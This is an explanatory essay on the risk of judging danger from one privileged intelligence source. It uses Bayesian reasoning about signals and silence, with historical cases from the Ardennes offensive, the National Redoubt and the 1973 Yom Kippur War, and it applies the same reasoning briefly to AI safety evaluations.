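# Relying on a single source of intelligence or evaluation when judging risk

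## Signals, evidence and what it means to rely on one source

Relying on a single source of intelligence or evaluation means judging risk by that source, whatever other sources indicate. This privileged source may be decrypted messages, the reports of one agent, a safety test, or a reading of what goes on inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its reports, or the absence of them, settle the judgement.

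Relying on a single source has a bad reputation, mostly because of wars. In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gomez (2025) cites as an intelligence error the heavy trust that American and other Western services placed in one unreliable Iraqi defector when they assessed Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. But plenty of sound judgements also rest on one source, and nobody has time to consult every source. Distinguishing good reliance from bad requires a way to determine how much an observation should change a judgement, and probability theory provides one.

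### What an observation is worth

A signal is an observation whose probability depends on whether the danger is present. Orders to call up reservists are a signal of war because governments issue them more often before wars than in ordinary months. An observation that is equally likely either way is noise, however alarming it looks.

A source can fail to report a danger, which is a miss, or report one that doesn't exist, which is a false alarm. When a source reports nothing, or a test finds nothing wrong, the result is called a null result. A null result can also be a signal, since a good source is silent more often when there is no danger.

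How far a signal should move a judgement depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the danger is present, divided by how probable it is if the danger is absent. Where the judgement should end up depends also on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs in comparable situations, before anyone takes the observation into account. Bayes' rule joins the two. In its simplest form it works with odds, so that "1 to 20" means one case with the danger for every twenty without:

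odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a country's neighbour sometimes moves troops towards the border, and one such movement in 21 has ended in an attack. Before any further information, the odds of an attack are therefore 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 per cent. The country also listens to the neighbour's military radio. Its listeners pick up mobilisation orders eight times in ten when an attack is coming, and similar orders one time in ten when the troops are only on exercise. The likelihood ratio of an intercepted order is therefore 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. After an intercept, the odds rise to 8 to 20, a probability of about 29 per cent. If the listeners hear nothing, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.9, and the odds fall to 1 to 90, a probability of about 1 per cent.

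Even after an alarm from that source, which most people would call good, an attack is less likely than not. A commander who feels 95 per cent sure after hearing the intercept is acting as if the ratio were 380, which would require the listeners to raise a false alarm in only one exercise out of 475. The base rate matters just as much. For a neighbour that attacks after one troop movement in 201, the same intercept raises the probability of an attack to only about 4 per cent.

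Real cases seldom come with such tidy numbers, and records of past accuracy can mislead. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. By his own account, he was wrong only twice, presumably about the two world wars. If he made one forecast a year, he was right 46 times out of 48. Yet his denials were worthless as signals because he would have issued them whether war was coming or not, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 1.

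False alarms are also hard to count. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on cases where analysts correctly predict war, but the attacker calls it off because the element of surprise is lost. The warning then appears to have been wrong. So a source that faces an adversary may have been right more often than its score indicates.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes an analyst who must choose between alerting a decision maker now and waiting until more is known. She updates her prior probabilities using signals that may be independent or correlated. Independence matters because two reports add less information when they share an error.

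### When use becomes over-reliance

Over-reliance means giving a source more weight than its record, coverage and independence justify, or neglecting other sources because of that source. A source's record is its history of misses and false alarms, and its coverage is the range of dangers it could detect. Sources are independent when their errors have no common cause, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

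Heavy use of a single source can pass that test. In 1993 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had an informant among a group of extremists who planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other New York landmarks. They were arrested while mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, recounts the case in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008). An informant inside a plot is about as good a source on it as anyone could want. His silence about some other group would have been very weak evidence about that group, because he had no coverage there.

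Over-reliance takes three forms. The plainest is excess weight, as with the commander who treats a ratio of 8 as if it were 380.

Another mistake is to treat the source's silence as safety. In the invented case, silence was some evidence of safety, but only because the listeners caught eight attacks in ten. If the neighbour had sent all its orders by courier, both in war and on exercise, the listeners would have heard nothing whether or not an attack was coming, and the probability of attack would have stayed at 5 per cent however long the quiet lasted.

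Neglecting the other sources does damage more slowly. People who trust one source stop collecting from the others, or keep collecting but stop reading what they collect. After some years, their judgement rests on one source because no other is left. By then nobody can check that source's record, because finding its errors usually takes a second source.

### Collectors, analysts and testers

Intelligence services separate collection from analysis. Collectors obtain the raw material, which includes signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and emissions) and human intelligence (information from people). Analysts work out what it means. In all-source analysis, they read every kind of material together and, in principle, have no stake in any one collector's product. They send decision makers the result, which is called finished intelligence.

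Both raw data and finished assessments can become privileged sources, and Betts gives an example of each. A US Senate committee held that decision makers' preference for the latest raw data over refined analysis had contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the failure came largely from the reverse habit. People disregarded warning indicators because these contradicted finished intelligence that minimised the possibility of war. (An indicator is an observable event that an organisation has decided in advance to treat as a sign of a particular threat.) Because a finished assessment looks like the sum of all the sources, people can easily forget that relying on it may lead them to disregard a new one.

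AI development has a similar division of labour. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it will mislead a user. An interpretability finding is an inference from the model's internal activity about what the model represents or computes. Both produce misses and false alarms. Someone still has to judge, as an analyst would, how far these results apply to the model's actual use.

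### Rival explanations of failure

After a surprise attack, investigators nearly always find that warnings had been available. The political scientist James Wirtz calls this the "first law of intelligence failure". Scholars have long disputed why the warnings did no good. Gomez finds no agreed definition of intelligence failure in the case studies, and argues that failures of intelligence are rarely the only reason a country is caught unprepared. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) challenges the standard accounts and sorts the literature into three schools. The traditional school blames analysts' and leaders' beliefs and habits of mind, the reformist school blames organisation, and the school Dahl calls contrarian blames collection.

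The traditional school owes most to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She held that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy as it had of Japan in 1941, but that noise obscured the important signals. In passages that the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes, she describes how signals competed in Washington with a mass of material from Europe, and how people attended to those that fitted their expectations. Relevant signals are much easier to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows what to look for.

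In Bayes' rule, a fixed belief sets the prior odds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) says that in 1973 Israeli intelligence had ample material showing that Egypt and Syria intended to attack, but subordinated it to a preconception that ruled an attack out. If "ruled out" means prior odds of zero, the odds would stay at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

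Wohlstetter does not fit neatly into one school, though. She also describes organisational faults, including rivalry between the Navy's war planners and its intelligence staff, and tight restrictions on MAGIC, the decrypted Japanese messages. A few key people saw the messages briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way. She concedes a gap in the material itself too, since none of the last-minute estimates listed Pearl Harbor among the likely targets.

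Betts, the pessimist of this literature, argues that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms wither, so no reorganisation will end failure. He blames major failures more on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, than on analysts who overlook data. He adds that the usual remedies are either impractical or create new problems while solving old ones. His case that some failures will always happen is persuasive, but it leaves open how many a better arrangement could prevent.

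Reformists are more hopeful. Amy Zegart called organisational deficiencies the "root cause" of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States created a Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center for much the same reason. Dahl replies that the same agencies that broke up the New York plot in 1993 had failed to stop the bombing of the World Trade Center a few months earlier. This is better evidence than most in this field because the organisation stayed the same while the result changed. But it is only one pair of cases, and Dahl himself says that the bombing had pushed the police to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen.

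Dahl's own explanation starts from the complaint that scholars study the attacks that succeed and neglect the ones that fail. The plots he examined failed because officials had precise information about them from informants, public tips and surveillance. He concludes that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack has probably not been collected yet. His sample is the weak point because, as he grants, none of the recently foiled plots was the work of al-Qaeda's "first team", and methods that catch amateurs may not catch professionals.

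Dahl's later position is more mixed. In the *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), he accepts that earlier warnings turn up after almost every major failure, but says they are too often broad and long-term, while prevention needs precise ones. He also calls for "receptivity", by which he means that leaders know and trust their intelligence advisers well enough to listen.

### Where over-reliance fits

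Over-reliance is an alternative to all of these explanations, and one question helps to separate them: would the people involved have judged differently if they had given proper weight to the material they already had? If so, over-reliance is a good candidate. If nothing they had supported the right conclusion, the failure was one of collection. If the right report sat unread in another agency, the failure was one of organisation. If people read the report and explained it away, as they would have done with any report that said the same, the cause was a fixed belief.

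Iraq shows how hard this can be to apply. According to a review in The American Interest (2007) of a later book by Betts, he regards the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq as more a failure of collection than of analysis, because it was the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available. Gomez argues that the services trusted one defector too much. If Betts is right, weighing the same evidence carefully would have led to the same mistake, and Gomez's diagnosis is much weaker. But the two views are also compatible, because when little intelligence is collected, there is little to contradict a single source, and people give it more weight than they would if they could compare it with others.

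The causes also reinforce one another in other ways. An essay in E-International Relations notes that policy makers who receive differing assessments tend to look for the optimistic one that supports their policy. A source can therefore become privileged for reasons other than its accuracy, and each report that agrees with the policy makers then strengthens the belief that led them to favor it. Officials also restrict access to a valuable source, as they did with MAGIC, so fewer people can challenge how others interpret it.

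Someone who has to make a judgement of risk, or check one, can therefore take it apart with these questions, in this order:

1. Which source does the judgement rest on, and would it stand without that source?
2. If the source has been silent, how probable was that silence if the danger was present?
3. Can the people or the AI model under observation adapt to the measure?
4. If the source is a safety test of an AI model, what does the result show about the model outside the test?
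5. If the evidence comes from inside the model, how reliable is that kind of reading, and what can confirm it?
6. How many of the sources are independent?
7. What judgement do they support when someone combines them?
8. Does every source, including the unwelcome one, get a hearing from the person who decides?

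## Finding out which source a judgement rests on

People checking a judgement of risk usually start with its conclusion and a list of sources. The list gives little idea of how much each source matters. An estimate can cite a dozen sources and still depend on one of them, and the people who wrote it may not have noticed.

### Taking the sources away

The removal test is a simple way to find out:

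1. Write down the conclusion and roughly how probable it is.
2. List every source behind it, including those that gave only a null result.
3. Take away each source in turn and judge again from the rest.

If the conclusion changes when one source goes, and holds when any of the others goes, it rests on that source.

In an invented case, analysts put the odds that a neighbouring army will attack this month at 1 to 4. Prisoners then talk of an attack, and the analysts give this a likelihood ratio of 3. Air photographs show extra trains, with a ratio of 2. The codebreakers have read no attack order, and the analysts think such silence ten times as probable without an attack as with one, which is a ratio of 1/10. If the three sources are independent, the ratios multiply:

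| Sources counted | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 to 40 | 13% |
| Without the prisoners | 2 to 40 | 5% |
| Without the photographs | 3 to 40 | 7% |
| Without the codebreakers' silence | 6 to 4 | 60% |

With all three sources, the analysts conclude that an attack is unlikely. They would conclude the same without either the prisoners or the photographs, but without the silence they would expect an attack. Someone who saw only that the estimate cited three sources probably wouldn't guess that two of them suggested an attack.

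In the reverse test, the analysts keep the favoured source and work out what the others would have to report to overturn it. Here the starting odds and the codebreakers' silence together put the odds of an attack at 1 to 40, so the evidence from prisoners and photographs would need a combined likelihood ratio of 40 to make an attack as likely as not. If the analysts would never give that evidence so much weight, whatever it showed, the codebreakers' silence has already determined their conclusion.

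Both tests can mislead. If two reports repeat the same informant, each will look dispensable because the other still contains his account, so the analyst has to remove both together. A conclusion that survives every removal may have several good supports, or it may rest on no source at all. The analyst can tell which by asking whether a different report from the favoured source could have changed the conclusion. If no report from any source would have changed it, the judgement rests on a fixed belief.

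### The Ardennes, December 1944

On 16 December 1944 the German army attacked through the Ardennes, in Belgium and Luxembourg, and surprised the American and British commanders. The Allies suffered about 70,000 casualties in the battle, according to *The Ardennes Campaign* (Pogue, 1980). Forrest Pogue, who wrote the US Army's official account of General Eisenhower's command, told an audience of American signals analysts that "undue reliance on intercept material" had made people forget how to use ordinary methods of intelligence.

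The intercepts were Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence that codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England got from enciphered German radio messages. Deutsch writes in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* that when Ultra was working fully, the Western Allies often knew nearly everything about the strength and position of Hitler's forces. Staff at Bletchley kept weekly charts of German supplies. By Deutsch's count, only the Ardennes attack and some of Rommel's offensives in Africa caught the Western Allies unprepared after the fall of France.

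Hitler kept the plan for the Ardennes offensive off the radio. Barth (1993), in *Battle of the Bulge*, says that couriers with armed Gestapo escorts carried the messages about it, and that everyone who knew of it signed an oath of silence on pain of death. Ground units in the Eifel, the German forest where the attackers assembled, did not use their radios. Deutsch thinks the radio ban should itself have been ample warning that something unusual was happening.

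Pogue accidentally ran something close to a removal test on this case. In 1946 and 1947, when he did not yet know that the lost secret source was codebreaking, he had an assistant collate the intelligence reports of every unit, from special battalions up to the Supreme Commander, covering 1 September to the day of the attack. He found it "astonishing" how good a picture prisoners, aircraft, patrols, spies and local people had given. The assistant already knew the attack had happened, so Wohlstetter's warning about hindsight applies.

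Some of those reports were quite specific. In the month before the attack, Barth says, one American reconnaissance group flew 361 missions and counted 242 of them as successful. Allied aircraft photographed hospital trains and flatcars loaded with Tiger tanks. But only three missions covered the Eifel between 10 and 15 December, because air officers gave the army's requests for that area low priority. On the night of the 15th, four captured Germans said their units were about to attack. Allied interrogators had heard that before and filed the reports.

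Pogue gives examples of how staffs explained the signs away. They thought German units moving into the Ardennes were replacing units moving out, since the Americans also used this quiet sector to break in new troops. When the Germans issued strict orders to save petrol, the staffs inferred that petrol was running out. They concluded that a new tank army, the Sixth Panzer Army, must be a reserve to meet the coming Allied offensive. Each reading was reasonable, and Pogue says they all rested on the theory that Ultra would have given warning of an attack.

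### Three headquarters and their use of Ultra

All the main American headquarters received Ultra, but they handled it differently. General Omar Bradley's 12th Army Group, under Eisenhower's Supreme Headquarters, commanded several armies, including First Army, which held the Ardennes, and General Patton's Third Army to the south. In *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, Van Doren (2005) reconstructs the headquarters' routines from the Ultra officers' own reports.

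At Third Army the intelligence chief, Colonel Oscar Koch, kept Ultra away from the officer who tracked the positions of German units. That officer built his picture from everything else, and Koch then compared it with Ultra. This daily removal test has an advantage over one that starts after the estimate is finished, because analysts who have seen the favoured source let it shape how they read everything else and can't easily stop. On 9 December Third Army's intelligence staff told Patton that the Germans opposite the Ardennes had four divisions in the line and five more in reserve, and he authorised limited contingency planning. The next day Third Army wrote in its summary that the Germans probably intended a spoiling offensive, an attack to disrupt Allied preparations.

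At 12th Army Group, by contrast, the officers who received Ultra also drafted the estimates of the enemy, as two of them, Murnane and Orr, explain in their memorandum of May 1945, *Use of Ultra at 12th Army Group*. The head of the section that tracked German units saw Ultra too. According to Van Doren, this let him guide how the staff interpreted ordinary sources and stop reports that contradicted what Ultra had established. This was a sensible way to keep errors out of circulation, since Ultra was usually right. But it also meant that the routine failed the reverse test, because a patrol's report could confirm Ultra or add to it but had little chance of correcting it.

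On 12 December the army group's intelligence chief, Brigadier General Edwin Sibert, announced that attrition was "steadily sapping the strength of the German forces". Some of the confidence expressed in his reports may have been a matter of style. Sibert told Pogue that his staff had asked a well-known writer to liven them up because nobody was reading them.

According to Pogue, First Army's intelligence chief, Colonel B. A. Dickson, disliked sources from outside his own headquarters and gave his Ultra officer other work. Until early December he showed his commander the decrypts unsorted and without comment. Of the three intelligence chiefs, he probably depended on Ultra least, and on 10 December he did warn of a large counterattack.

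Dickson later claimed to have foreseen the battle. Pogue and Barth both doubt it, because he expected the attack well north of the Ardennes. He was also on leave in Paris when the attack began, and staff needed some hours to find him. Van Doren more generously credits his warning with naming the right German objective, the destruction of the First and Ninth US Armies. Either way, First Army was no better prepared than its neighbours, so relying less on Ultra was not enough to produce a useful warning.

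### Whether Ultra was to blame

Several officers later said that they had relied too heavily on Ultra. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, prints some of their remarks, though without references. Sibert called signals intelligence a source "upon which we had come to rely too much". Adolph Rosengarten, the Ultra officer at First Army, said that clues from open sources "were not heeded as no clues came from Ultra". Bradley wrote in his second autobiography that his intelligence staff had come to see Ultra as "virtually infallible". Robert Allen, one of Koch's assistants, disagreed. He thought the intelligence was there but the commanders and some of their intelligence chiefs had failed to act on it.

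Van Doren calls Bradley's claims unsupportable. Ultra was still producing intelligence. Between October 1944 and the end of January 1945, Bletchley sent the field commands more than 11,000 messages, about half of them on the western front. Van Doren lists 29 decrypts or groups of decrypts, from 18 September to 15 December, that pointed to an offensive. They showed that Sepp Dietrich, an aggressive SS general, commanded the new Sixth Panzer Army. They also included requests for fighters to protect troop trains, orders to photograph the Meuse crossings, and an order on 10 December for radio silence in Dietrich's army.

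Decrypted Japanese messages were more explicit. Hitler had told the Japanese ambassador in September that he would open a large offensive in the west, and his foreign minister repeated this in November. Twelve days after the attack, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service submitted a review of the signs in the German Ultra material. The review survives as The National Archives' *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* (1944).

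So Ultra lacked only the date and place of the attack. This weakens Bradley's excuse, though less than Van Doren supposes. Barth points out that many of the decrypts fitted a counterattack against the next Allied offensive just as well as an attack launched first, so their likelihood ratio between the two was not far from 1. The foreign minister's words were harder to read as signs of a counterattack, but Barth thinks many officers took them as an attempt to reassure an ally.

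Van Doren also argues that no staff could have worked from Ultra alone, because a bare decrypt meant little without context from other sources. But this shows only that staffs used other sources to interpret Ultra. They could have done that every day and still never rejected Ultra because of a prisoner's statement or a patrol report.

His best evidence is what 12th Army Group itself had written earlier. On 17 November, after a German attack in the Dutch marshes, its staff wrote that the enemy could mass two divisions close to the Allied lines "without any of our sources becoming aware of it". Four days later they still thought a major German counter-offensive possible. By 12 December they were describing a German army about to collapse. Three more weeks without an attack order in Ultra seem too little to explain that change, especially since the staff had just written that such an order might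 never show up.

Van Doren blames Bradley's quarrel with the British commander, Field Marshal Montgomery, over who should lead the main thrust into Germany, arguing that it had absorbed Bradley's attention. When Eisenhower's intelligence chief, Major General Kenneth Strong, warned him about the Ardennes on 14 December, Bradley answered, "Let them come!"

How staffs treated Ultra's own hints also suggests a fixed belief. If they had simply deferred to Ultra, they should have worried about the Meuse photographs and the ambassador's reports, but they explained these away, as they did the evidence from prisoners. Pogue himself lists assumptions unrelated to Ultra. The Allies thought the war was nearly over, and they expected the Germans not to attack in conditions in which the Allies would not have attacked. Montgomery's intelligence chief wrote that a surprise before Christmas was to be expected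 if Hitler was running operations, but he set the idea aside because he wrongly thought the cautious Field Marshal von Rundstedt was in charge.

The officers' testimony can't settle the question, because most of them had something to gain. Shortly after the war, Sibert told Pogue that the loss of a secret source excused him. Bradley first explained the surprise as a calculated risk, then cited Ultra after the secret came out in the 1970s. Rosengarten's remark deserves more weight, since he was not defending his own estimate.

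Dependence on Ultra looks like a real but secondary cause. At 12th Army Group the belief that Germany was finished probably came first, and the lack of warning from Ultra then helped that belief survive contrary reports. An episode in Van Doren's account supports this, because it shows that 12th Army Group's headquarters held material that could alarm a reader who did not share that belief. The 4th Infantry Division held the southern end of the sector that the Germans were about to attack, and was already uneasy about a build-up opposite. On 13 December its commander sent his intelligence officer to the headquarters, which was nearby. The information the officer brought back persuaded the commander to recall his men from rest areas.

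Much of the contrary evidence never got that far. Van Doren went through six books on the battle and counted 24 front-line reports of German preparations between 13 and 15 December. Four reached First Army, and one reached 12th Army Group. According to a veteran's account from 2003, a radio intelligence company had located eight German divisions along the front it was watching, but its lieutenant refused to send the report up because higher headquarters said there were only four.

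### The National Redoubt

A few months later Allied staffs made nearly the reverse mistake. In the spring of 1945 Supreme Headquarters came to believe that the Nazi leadership was preparing a "National Redoubt", a fortress in the Alps where picked SS troops would fight on. Meek's master's thesis, *ULTRA and the Myth of the German "National Redoubt"* (1999), traces the idea to American agents in Switzerland. German propaganda then encouraged it, and from January 1945 Joseph Goebbels had a special section inventing stories about underground factories and bomb-proof stores. The weekly summary from Supreme Headquarters on 11 March described mountains defended by "the most efficient secret weapons yet invented".

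The Ultra decrypts that seemed to confirm the redoubt were weak evidence for it, because the moves they revealed were almost as likely without one. One decrypt in February and seven in March showed German command staffs and ministries leaving Berlin, many of them for the south. Allied and Soviet armies were about to cut Germany in two, so its leaders needed a southern headquarters whether or not they planned a last stand.

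Meek also notes that the decrypts of those weeks contained no orders sending fighting units to the region, nothing about stocks of food or weapons, and no instructions to whoever was supposed to run the defence. In December staffs had treated the absence of an attack order as strong evidence against an attack, yet in March the much broader absence was hardly treated as evidence against the fortress.

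Others with access to intelligence drew the opposite conclusion. On 31 March the intelligence chief of the southern army group wrote that Germany was probably "already too shattered to form a Redoubt". The Joint Intelligence Committee in London accepted that government departments were moving south, but thought that some of the digging in the Alps was part of a wider programme to disperse German industry.

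Meek believes that the myth of the redoubt would probably have died with the Rhine crossings in March if Ultra had not kept it alive. The dates only partly support this. The summary of 11 March already asserted that the redoubt existed, based on agents' reports and air photographs, before most of the decrypts had arrived. Without Ultra the belief would have had less authority, but it would still have stood because it rested on something else, much of which was fear of another Ardennes. Strong later said that the redoubt "might not be there", but that after the Ardennes he was taking no more chances.

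That is a reasonable argument for taking precautions. Even an improbable fortress could justify committing a few divisions if storming it later would mean many deaths. The error was to let the need for caution raise the estimate of how likely the fortress was to exist. The Americans who entered the Alps in May found white flags and traffic jams. It is hard to say how much harm the mistake did. Eisenhower turned his main effort away from Berlin and towards the south partly because of the redoubt, but Soviet forces were already far closer to Berlin than his own.

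### How dependence grows

Ultra had shown the Allies that their deception plan for the Normandy landings was working, and two months after the landings it gave Bradley advance information about a German counterattack at Mortain. A record like that is a good reason for trust, but it covers only cases in which the Germans used radio, and that limit becomes easier to forget as the record grows.

Meek says that Eisenhower's intelligence chief in North Africa relied almost exclusively on Ultra and played down ordinary sources. In early 1943 a German attack at the Kasserine Pass surprised the Americans, and Eisenhower replaced the chief with Strong. This did not solve the problem, as Allied staffs faced much the same complaint less than two years later.

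Secrecy gives a source prestige, because few people may see it and access is a mark of rank. Deutsch describes how Ultra fascinated Winston Churchill, who received the same messages as his commanders and watched what they did about them, so anyone on the distribution list had good reason to take the messages seriously. Secrecy also protects a source from challenge, as it did with MAGIC. When Pogue asked about the failure in the Ardennes, Sibert told him that Pogue's security clearance was too low for him to hear the explanation. Secret listening devices held a similar position in Israel before the war of October 1973.

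The cost of a source probably also encourages reliance on it. Bletchley employed about 10,000 people. An organisation that has spent that much on one source has a strong reason to use it, and has less money and fewer good people left for its other sources.

People who rely on one source can then lose their skill at analysing others. Pogue says that the Ultra officer had been giving intelligence staffs the story for months, so they no longer analysed ordinary material with care. Some of the other sources were also providing less information. Once the armies entered Germany, they left behind the friendly civilians who had helped in France. Barth reports that not one agent of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime spy agency, got through the German lines before the offensive. Some intelligence chiefs distrusted these agents and restricted their movements.

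Historians can't rerun December 1944 without Ultra, but experimenters can compare judgements made with and without a particular source. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a simple flight simulation in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to events. Some students also had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid was very reliable, but it occasionally missed an event that the gauges, which were always accurate, plainly showed. Students with the aid responded to about 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it responded to about 97 per cent of them.

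For those events, removing the favoured source improved the result. The aid's users also made a second kind of error, which was that they usually followed its instructions when the gauges contradicted them. They were students with little training and little at stake, so the percentages will not apply to an army headquarters.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots were also prone to the effect, and that crews of two were as prone to it as pilots on their own. Neither training about the bias nor display prompts to verify the automated information made any difference. Telling people to check may therefore do less than Koch's arrangement, which gave his officer no favoured source to rely on while he worked.

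## Working out what silence from a source proves

In December 1944 the Allied staffs took Ultra's silence as a sign that no attack was coming. But a source can be silent for four reasons:

1. Nothing is happening.
2. The source is off. A device has no power, an agent has stopped reporting, or nobody is reading what comes in.
3. The adversary has kept the matter off that channel, as Hitler did by using couriers.
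4. The danger has taken a form that the source does not watch for.

Only the first possibility is reassuring, and silence alone rarely shows which one is true. With small changes, the list also applies to a safety test that finds nothing wrong with an AI model.

### The arithmetic of silence

In an invented example, the chance of an attack this week is 10 per cent before anyone consults the source. When the source is on, it reports 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks without one. It is therefore silent in 10 per cent of attack weeks and 95 per cent of other weeks, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.105. Silence lowers the odds of an attack from 1:9 to roughly 1:86, a probability of about 1.2 per cent.

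Now suppose that the source is only 30 per cent likely to be on. A source that is off is silent whatever happens, so the two probabilities become:

silence if an attack is coming = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73

silence if no attack is coming = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.985

The likelihood ratio is now about 0.74, so silence lowers the chance of attack only to about 7.6 per cent, more than six times the chance if the source were certainly on.

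Improving the source would hardly help. Even if it never missed an attack or gave a false alarm when on, a 30 per cent chance of being on would leave the risk at 7.2 per cent after silence. Confirming that the existing, imperfect source is on and still silent lowers the risk to 1.2 per cent. Phoning whoever runs the equipment to check that it is on may therefore be more useful than improving it.

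The third and fourth reasons differ a little because the source keeps operating and can still give false alarms, but some attacks bypass it. If half of all attacks bypass the source, it is silent before 52.5 per cent of them (half of 10 per cent plus half of 95 per cent).

| State of the source | Silence if attack | Silence if no attack | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly on, and any attack would use the channel and form it watches | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.2% |
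| 30% likely to be on | 0.73 | 0.985 | 7.6% |
| Certainly on, but half of attacks would bypass it | 0.525 | 0.95 | 5.8% |
| 80% likely to be on, 80% likely that an attack would use the channel, 80% likely that it would take the expected form | 0.525 | 0.96 | 5.7% |
| Certainly off | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The fourth row is probably the most common in practice. Together, the doubts make the remaining risk nearly five times as large as in the first row, though an analyst who is fairly confident on all three points might ignore them.

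Unless the listener specifies, a report of "nothing heard" could mean that a line carried only routine traffic or that it carried none. Most channels carry some routine traffic, so when even that stops, the stoppage is an observation with its own likelihood ratio. If a line goes dead in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks, but in half of the weeks before an attack because the attackers cut it or stop using it, then a dead line has a ratio of 10 and raises the chance of attack from 10 to 53 per cent. The German radio ban in the Eifel was a stoppage of this kind.

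### Israel's "special means" in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israel depended on reservists, who needed time to mobilise, and its leaders counted on at least 48 hours' warning. Much of their confidence came from secret listening devices on Egyptian lines, officially called the "special means of collection". The few people who knew about the devices called them Israel's "insurance policy".

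Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* gathers many participants' recollections and some of their testimony to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the failure. It quotes the American journalist Howard Blum, who describes battery-operated bugs on telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. Once Unit 848, the army's signals intelligence unit, sent the bugs a signal, its operators could hear both the calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood.

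The unit's commander, Yoel Ben Porat, promised Prime Minister Golda Meir in the summer of 1972 that she would have timely warning. In May 1973, an Egyptian exercise alarmed Israel into preparing for war, but intercepts from the devices showed that it was only an exercise. This seemed to support his promise, and senior officers became confident that the devices would give them 48 hours' notice of a real attack.

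The events of May 1973 only weakly supported that belief. Egypt did not attack, so the episode showed that the devices could be used to recognise an exercise. It gave no direct evidence of how often they would miss a war, which mostly determines the value of their silence as evidence.

That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. Israel Hayom says it had no direct link to the special means, while The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) says it was one of those devices. Either way, Military Intelligence became cautious. From June it used the devices only intermittently, testing them for a few hours every few weeks to maintain them, and only its head, Major General Eli Zeira, could order them turned on.

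For an official who didn't know whether Zeira had given that order, the devices' silence was almost no evidence of safety. If the tests took six hours in every three weeks, there was about a 1 per cent chance that the devices were on at a random moment. If, while on, they had the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as the invented source, silence would lower a 10 per cent risk only to 9.9 per cent.

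On 1 October the Egyptian army began another exercise, which concealed its preparations for the attack. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, says that Zeira's head of research, his head of collection (Colonel Menachem Digli) and Ben Porat all demanded that he switch the devices on. Zeira refused, partly for fear of losing them and partly because he was convinced there would be no war. Digli told him the devices were designed for emergencies like this one.

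Zeira's superiors thought the devices were already switched on. On the morning of Friday 5 October, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied that it was "totally quiet".

The chief of staff, David Elazar, believed the same. According to Ben Porat, Elazar twice asked Zeira that week whether all the sources were in use, and Zeira said yes. Elazar later explained that because he knew what the devices could do, he took the lack of warning from them to mean "that everything is okay". He told the commission that he learned only after the war that they had been off. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, testified that he had been "completely certain" the devices were on all the time.

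Zeira told the commission that he, too, had considered what would happen if his researchers were wrong. His insurance, he said, was that he could ask his excellent sources for unequivocal confirmation. But he intended to do so only if he came to doubt the researchers, and he hardly doubted them. He had not consulted Elazar about the devices because it was not in his nature to pass his responsibilities upward. Zeira therefore controlled both the official assessment and the equipment that might have disproved it.

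Bar-Joseph criticizes the leaders for asking only what the devices were producing, never whether they were working. According to Ben Porat, Elazar did ask, but a subordinate can answer "are all the sources in use?" with one reassuring word. Elazar would have learned more by asking which lines the operators had listened to, during which hours, and what ordinary traffic they had heard.

### Whether the devices could have helped

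Participants and historians still disagree about whether the devices were on in the last days before the war. Colonel Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the technical unit responsible for them, says Zeira allowed only a technical check on the night of 4 October, which had to finish by six the next morning. By his account, the devices had been off for at least three hours when Zeira answered Dayan.

Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document written by the operator proving that the devices were on from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday. He said a technical check takes fifteen minutes, not nine hours. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports him, and has seen a telegram from Friday afternoon in which the operator listed for Digli the lines he had targeted and the few, mostly insignificant things he had heard. Kipnis adds that a routine check would not have needed Zeira's order. Bar-Joseph replies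 that one device kept working for some hours because of a malfunction.

Documents from the time are better evidence than memories forty years later, so Zeira may well be right that this was more than a brief check. But that helps his case less than he thinks, because Elazar and Galili believed that the devices had been listening all week, and neither side claims that they were on between Monday and Thursday afternoon. The war began on Saturday afternoon, so the whole nine-hour session fell within the 48 hours in which the devices were supposed to give warning. If they were fully on and picked up nothing of value, they failed to warn of the attack and had always been a weaker safeguard than the leaders believed.

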